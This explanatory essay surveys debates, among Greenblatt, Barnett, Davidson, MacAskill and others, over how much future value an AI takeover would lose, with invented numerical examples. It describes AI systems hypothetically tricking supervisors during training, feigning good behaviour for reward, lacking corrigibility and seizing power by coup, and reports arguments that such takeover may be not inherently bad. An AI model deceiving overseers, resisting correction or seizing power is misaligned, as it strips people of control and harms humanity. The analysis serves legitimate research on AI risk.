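Barnett's 15% for unaligned AI is relative to aligned AI, while MacAskill's lower figure for a surviving humanity is relative to the best future within reach. The gap between the two figures therefore does not mean that either of them prefers unaligned AI.

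### Why takeover lowers the estimate

Greenblatt says he would be reasonably happy to hand the universe to aliens. He values that outcome somewhat less mainly because some aliens might be sadistic or lack empathy. He would also be fairly happy to hand it to dogs that people had carefully made as intelligent as humans while keeping whatever is essential to being a dog. He argues that aliens and dogs are in roughly the same position as us, and he gives less weight to those of his own values that seem to depend on accidents of evolution.

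He expects AI systems that take over to use the universe's resources worse. To explain why, he imagines systems trained on the equivalent of 100 million years of reading, mostly of low-quality text. Developers then select them harshly for results, including results they got by tricking their supervisors. He estimates that the models of 2023 were trained on the equivalent of at most about 3 million years of reading. He calls the scenario somewhat worse than the typical case he expects.

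Human extinction has little effect on his figure. He thinks a takeover would probably leave some people alive. He also doesn't consider a takeover that killed everyone much worse, because he cares mainly about how successors use the far future's resources. Even in his ideal future, few of those resources would go to sustaining literal humans.

Barnett finds it bizarre to rank aliens above AI systems, because AI systems, unlike aliens, have learned from human writing, and developers will try to align them. He compares this ranking to preferring aliens to our own genetically engineered descendants. He suspects that people who rank aliens higher are biased toward beings that evolved.

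Greenblatt answers that he is judging only the AI systems that succeed in taking over. He defines takeover as a coup or revolution by AI systems that breaks the law or bypasses the normal ways of transferring power. This would nearly always go against their creators' intentions, so he treats it as strong evidence that the creators failed to give them good values.

An invented example shows how much it can matter if AI systems with bad values are more likely to seize power. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the most powerful AI systems have good values and a 40% chance that they have bad ones. A future run by good systems would be worth 90, and one run by bad systems would be worth 5. Weighted by those odds, an AI-run future is worth 56 on average. But suppose that good systems would seize power 5% of the time and bad ones 55% of the time. The chance of a takeover is 25%, and only 12% of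 takeovers involve good systems, so the average future after a takeover is worth about 15.

Barnett doubts that takeover is strong evidence about an AI's values, partly because he finds the word ambiguous. He asks whether Europe took over the world during the age of imperialism, and whether smart people control it now. He thinks an AI takeover is almost inevitable and not inherently bad on some definitions, and bad but not particularly likely on others. If good and bad systems in the example were equally likely to end up in charge, learning that AI was in charge would not be evidence about its values, and the average would stay at 56. Greenblatt's 10–30% is therefore an estimate for coups and does not apply to a handover that people chose.

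Barnett's own 15% falls within Greenblatt's range, and Greenblatt wondered whether they disagreed only slightly about the numbers. But they use different standards. Barnett says he cares less about humanity as a species than about the people who exist now, their relationships and communities, their present values, and conscious beings having good experiences. Much of this will be gone in a century, which is why he halves the value of aligned AI if it arrives 100 years late. One commenter was surprised by the size of the drop, since a simple utilitarian calculation would leave the value close to 100%.

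In 2024, Barnett concluded that alignment might be roughly neutral under total utilitarianism, which would put the loss from unaligned AI near zero. He has also put that loss at 85% using a different standard. His estimates could differ this much even if his expectations about how AI systems will behave stayed the same.

### Human takeover as the baseline

Preventing an AI takeover does not guarantee that humanity as a whole will run the future, because one person or a small group could use AI to seize power. Davidson compares the two kinds of takeover in a note he presents as rough. He gives no percentages but leans toward thinking that AI takeover would be less bad.

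Part of Davidson's reasoning is that selfishness has often paid off for humans, both during evolution and in everyday life, whereas developers try to reward only good conduct in AI systems and can monitor them far more closely than society can monitor people. Anyone who seized the world would also probably be unusually narcissistic, manipulative or callous. They might enjoy cruelty or want revenge, while an AI with merely strange aims would have no reason for either. He adds that an AI able to take over would have to be extremely capable, and so would be less likely to mishandle threats or risky technology, although a human ruler who took advice from AI could do equally well. A ruler with nothing left to fear might also behave better, since people often mistreat others to gain or keep power.

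But Davidson is much less sure about the values of future AI systems than about human values, and this makes selection more damaging for AI. In an example with invented numbers, AI systems score 70 on average for how well they would use the future, with a standard deviation of 30, and humans score 50, with a standard deviation of 10. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and the least restrained 16% of each group would seize power if they could. The table gives the average scores of those who would.

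| Correlation between restraint and good values | AI systems that seize power | Humans who seize power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 35 |
| 0.5 | 47 | 42 |
| 0 | 70 | 50 |

If only those with the worst values seize power, AI takeover is worse than human takeover, even though AI systems started 20 points ahead. If restraint is unrelated to values, AI systems keep the full 20-point lead. The two kinds of takeover are equally bad when the correlation between restraint and values is about 0.66.

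Davidson thinks an AI takeover would be only moderate evidence that the AI has bad values, because whether a system seizes power depends mostly on its *corrigibility* (its willingness to let people correct or overrule it) and its respect for law and property. A takeover would show that training had failed to make the system corrigible, but training might still have given it fairly good aims.

Several readers disagreed with Davidson about how hard alignment is. One, evhub, thinks the argument is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. He expected developers to rely increasingly on reinforcement learning that rewards results, as OpenAI did with its reasoning model o1, and thought this would make alignment much harder. Another commenter argued that a capable system would behave well during training whatever its goals, to get the reward, so developers would have little idea what those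 goals were. This commenter already expects the goals to be bad, so a takeover would hardly change his estimate.

Davidson had raised part of this worry himself. Training on automated tasks might produce a strong desire to solve hard problems, or an aversion to doing anything the task doesn't require. A system with such drives could use the future for something almost worthless to people. He still expects systems with some training in kindness and honesty to create a lot of value, even if they waste large parts of the future. He suggests training an AI software engineer in a simulated company, where it would deal with colleagues and customers, and people would sometimes check how it treated them.

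Davidson also expects AI systems to care about things that humans understand, because both tend to divide the world into the same broad concepts. A critic replied that reinforcement learning often produces goals the trainers never intended. Another reader pointed out that people can still understand an unintended goal. The critic agreed, citing a simple system that learned to identify rulers instead of tumours, but suspected that more complex systems would learn less recognisable goals. Even if that suspicion is wrong, a future devoted to an understandable but trivial goal could be worth very little.

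Commenters also disagreed about the risk of extinction under a human ruler. One argued that almost no ruler would want everyone dead, because most of what people want, apart from physical comfort, involves other people, even if they want only to be feared. A terrible regime might also improve as long as people survive. Another answered that a dictator with absolute power might find AI companions funnier, more attractive and more interesting than humans, and replace people with them.

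Distance could also be a reason to prefer a human ruler. One of Davidson's readers expects a dictator to have ugly preferences about the people nearby but few strong views about other galaxies, so most of the universe might turn out well. If value is proportional to resources, such a future could keep nearly all its potential value even if life on Earth were dreadful. But a ruler who wanted to live as long as possible might send probes to collect all the matter within reach, leaving none for anyone else.

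After reading Davidson's essay, one reader thought that human takeover would probably be better on average than AI takeover, though with significant uncertainty. The value of human takeover affects how much is gained by preventing AI takeover, because a human dictator might seize power instead. Suppose ordinary human control is worth 100, AI takeover 20 and human takeover 15, and the chance of AI takeover is 25%. Removing that risk gains 20 points if ordinary human control always replaces AI takeover. If a human dictator would seize power in 40% of the cases where AI takeover is prevented, the gain falls to 11.5 points.

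The gain could also be smaller because extra work on alignment makes a difference only in close cases. Another commenter suggests comparing worlds where developers barely fail with worlds where they barely succeed. An almost aligned AI would be more likely to keep some human values than a typical AI that took over. If its takeover preserved half the value of human control, preventing it would save 50 points instead of 80.

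### The expected loss from takeover

Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover at perhaps 25%. He used the same definition of takeover for this figure as for the share of value kept, so we can multiply the two:

25% × 70% = 17.5%

25% × 90% = 22.5%

On his guesses, the expected loss from takeover is 17.5–22.5% of the value of a future under human control. This is close to Christiano's 10–20%, but the agreement is weak evidence for either estimate. Christiano put the loss near 100% in the worst failures, so he could reach a similar total with a lower chance of failure.

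The next table starts from the middle of Greenblatt's range and changes one input at a time. It also assumes that human control would achieve 10% of the value of the best feasible future, which is the top of MacAskill's range. An AI that takes over is assumed to achieve 20% of the value that human control would have achieved, except in rows that change this figure.

| Inputs | Expected loss relative to human control | Expected value as a share of the best feasible future |
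|---|---|---|
| 25% chance of takeover, AI keeps 20%, human control reaches 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Chance of takeover is 5% | 4% | 9.6% |
| Chance of takeover is 50% | 40% | 6% |
| AI keeps nothing | 25% | 7.5% |
| AI keeps 90% | 2.5% | 9.75% |
| Human control reaches 1% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Human control reaches 50% | 20% | 40% |

For someone who broadly accepts Greenblatt's view of what AI systems would do, the chance of takeover matters most. Such a person already expects the systems to lose most of the future's value, so assuming they preserve none of it adds only five points to the expected loss, while doubling the chance of takeover adds 20. The share preserved matters more to someone who takes Barnett's utilitarian argument seriously, since the expected loss nearly disappears if the systems preserve 90% of the value. The expected loss could also rise well above 25% if the AI's future were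 worse than an empty universe. If an empty universe is worth zero and the AI's future had a negative value half the size of the value of human control, the expected loss would be 37.5%.

The last column depends far more on the value of the human-run future than on anything about AI. If a human-run future achieves 10% of the best feasible value, a future after an AI takeover achieves 1% to 3%. Preventing every takeover would raise the expected value only from 8% to 10%.

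### How much humans would lose anyway

*Supplement* (MacAskill 2026) approximates the expected value of the future by multiplying the chance that humanity survives (Surviving) by the value of the future if it does (Flourishing). MacAskill's example for Forethought uses an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one. The product is 8%, the same as in the first row of the table, although he did not derive it from Greenblatt's guesses. He says that a chance of survival above 80% and a value below 10% are close to his own views.

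If the chance of survival is 80% and surviving futures achieve 10% of the best possible value, the expected value is 8% of the best possible. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of two points. *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* explains that making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing the entire risk to survival.

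The factor of 36 depends heavily on MacAskill's guess about how good surviving futures will be. If they were worth 50% of the best feasible future, perfecting them would gain four times as much as guaranteeing survival. At 80%, the two gains would be equal. Perfecting the surviving futures gains more whenever the chance of survival is higher than their value as a share of the best feasible future.

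MacAskill later explained that the 20% risk was illustrative. In a comment quoted in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, he put his own figure a little lower and said that it covers both extinction and lock-in to futures worth almost nothing. A lower risk strengthens his conclusion. If the risk were 10%, perfecting the surviving futures would gain 81 times as much as guaranteeing survival.

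These ratios measure the size of the potential gain without accounting for how hard it would be to achieve. MacAskill thinks it is much less clear how to make surviving futures better, and *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* reports that he considers this the strongest argument against his view.

*The case for trying to make good futures better* uses a model with only two kinds of surviving future, near-best ones and others worth 1% as much. In that model, a 10% risk of extinction reduces expected value as much as lowering the odds of a near-best future by 1.9%. Almost all the expected value comes from the chance of a near-best future, so a small change in that chance has a large effect. If the other surviving futures were worth half as much as near-best ones, the loss from extinction would be much larger.

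Bentham's Bulldog makes the most pessimistic guess about a future without moral guidance. He thinks a compromise between reasonable moral views would achieve less than 10% of the optimal value, and that a future that nobody optimized for any moral view would achieve less than 10% as much value as the compromise. On these guesses, the unguided future would achieve less than 1% of the optimal value.

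He argues that the compromise falls short of the optimum because plausible moral views can differ greatly about which world is ideal. On one view of population ethics, more total wellbeing is always better. On another, adding a happy person improves the world only if that person's wellbeing is above a certain level. If the most efficient way to increase total wellbeing is to create enormous numbers of barely happy people, the second view's ideal world might score only about 1% on the first view. The first view's ideal world might be worse than nothing on the second.

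He expects the unguided future to fall far short of the compromise because hardly anyone would try to use resources well. People today rarely ask philosophers what would be best. A compromise might fill distant space with minds that are extremely well off on every theory of wellbeing, which he finds hard to imagine happening by chance.

These guesses make almost any attempt at a moral handover look worthwhile. Suppose an attempt either reaches the compromise or leaves a future worth nothing. If the unguided future is worth 10% of the compromise, the attempt needs only a 10% chance of success to match it. If success means reaching the optimum, the attempt needs only a 1% chance. But if the unguided future is worth half as much as the compromise, the attempt needs a 50% chance. Bentham's Bulldog does not recommend such a gamble, since he wants strong evidence of alignment before any handover.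 Still, the acceptable risk depends almost entirely on a ratio that he has guessed.

Comparing an outcome with the optimum also requires a standard of value. Bentham's Bulldog expects a good handover to reach the optimum if there are objective moral truths and the compromise if there aren't. But without such truths, there is no right set of values by which the compromise could achieve 10% of the optimum. It could only achieve some percentage of the best outcome according to each moral view, and he says it is unclear how high those percentages would be.

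### Building now or waiting

Barnett's figures allow a different calculation, because they put a price on delay. Suppose developers could either build powerful AI now, with a chance p of aligning it, or wait 100 years and certainly succeed. Building now is better if:

100p + 15(1 − p) > 50

This is true when p is above about 41%.

The value assigned to aligned AI in 100 years has the largest effect on this result. If it were 80 instead of 50, building now would need a 76% chance of success. If it were 99, close to what a simple utilitarian calculation would give, building now would need almost a 99% chance. The value of unaligned AI matters less. With aligned AI in 100 years still worth 50, the required chance is 50% if unaligned AI is worth nothing and 29% if it is worth 30.

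Waiting might not guarantee alignment either. If developers had a 50% chance of aligning AI in 100 years, waiting would be worth 37.5 on Barnett's figures, and building now would need only a 26% chance of alignment to match it. If a century of work did not improve the odds, building now would still be better if they were above 17%. Below that, waiting would be better because Barnett gives unaligned AI a higher value in 100 years than now.

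Few people propose waiting a whole century. If his values change linearly, then after ten years aligned AI is worth 95 and unaligned AI is worth 16. If the chance of alignment is 75% today, building now is worth 78.75. Waiting ten years would be worth the same if it raised that chance to about 79.4%, or by roughly 0.4 percentage points a year.

Greenblatt thinks that people who care mainly about the long-term future should keep delaying AI until another year would reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 0.01 to 0.1 percentage points. He suggests a threshold of about one percentage point a year for a view that considers only people who already exist and gives less weight to further improvements once their lives are long and comfortable. Barnett's figures imply a threshold between these two. Someone focused on the long-term future loses little from a year's delay, apart from the chance that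 something else goes wrong meanwhile, such as a nuclear war that leads to AI being built less safely. By Barnett's standard, each year of delay also takes away some of the people and relationships he wants the future to benefit.
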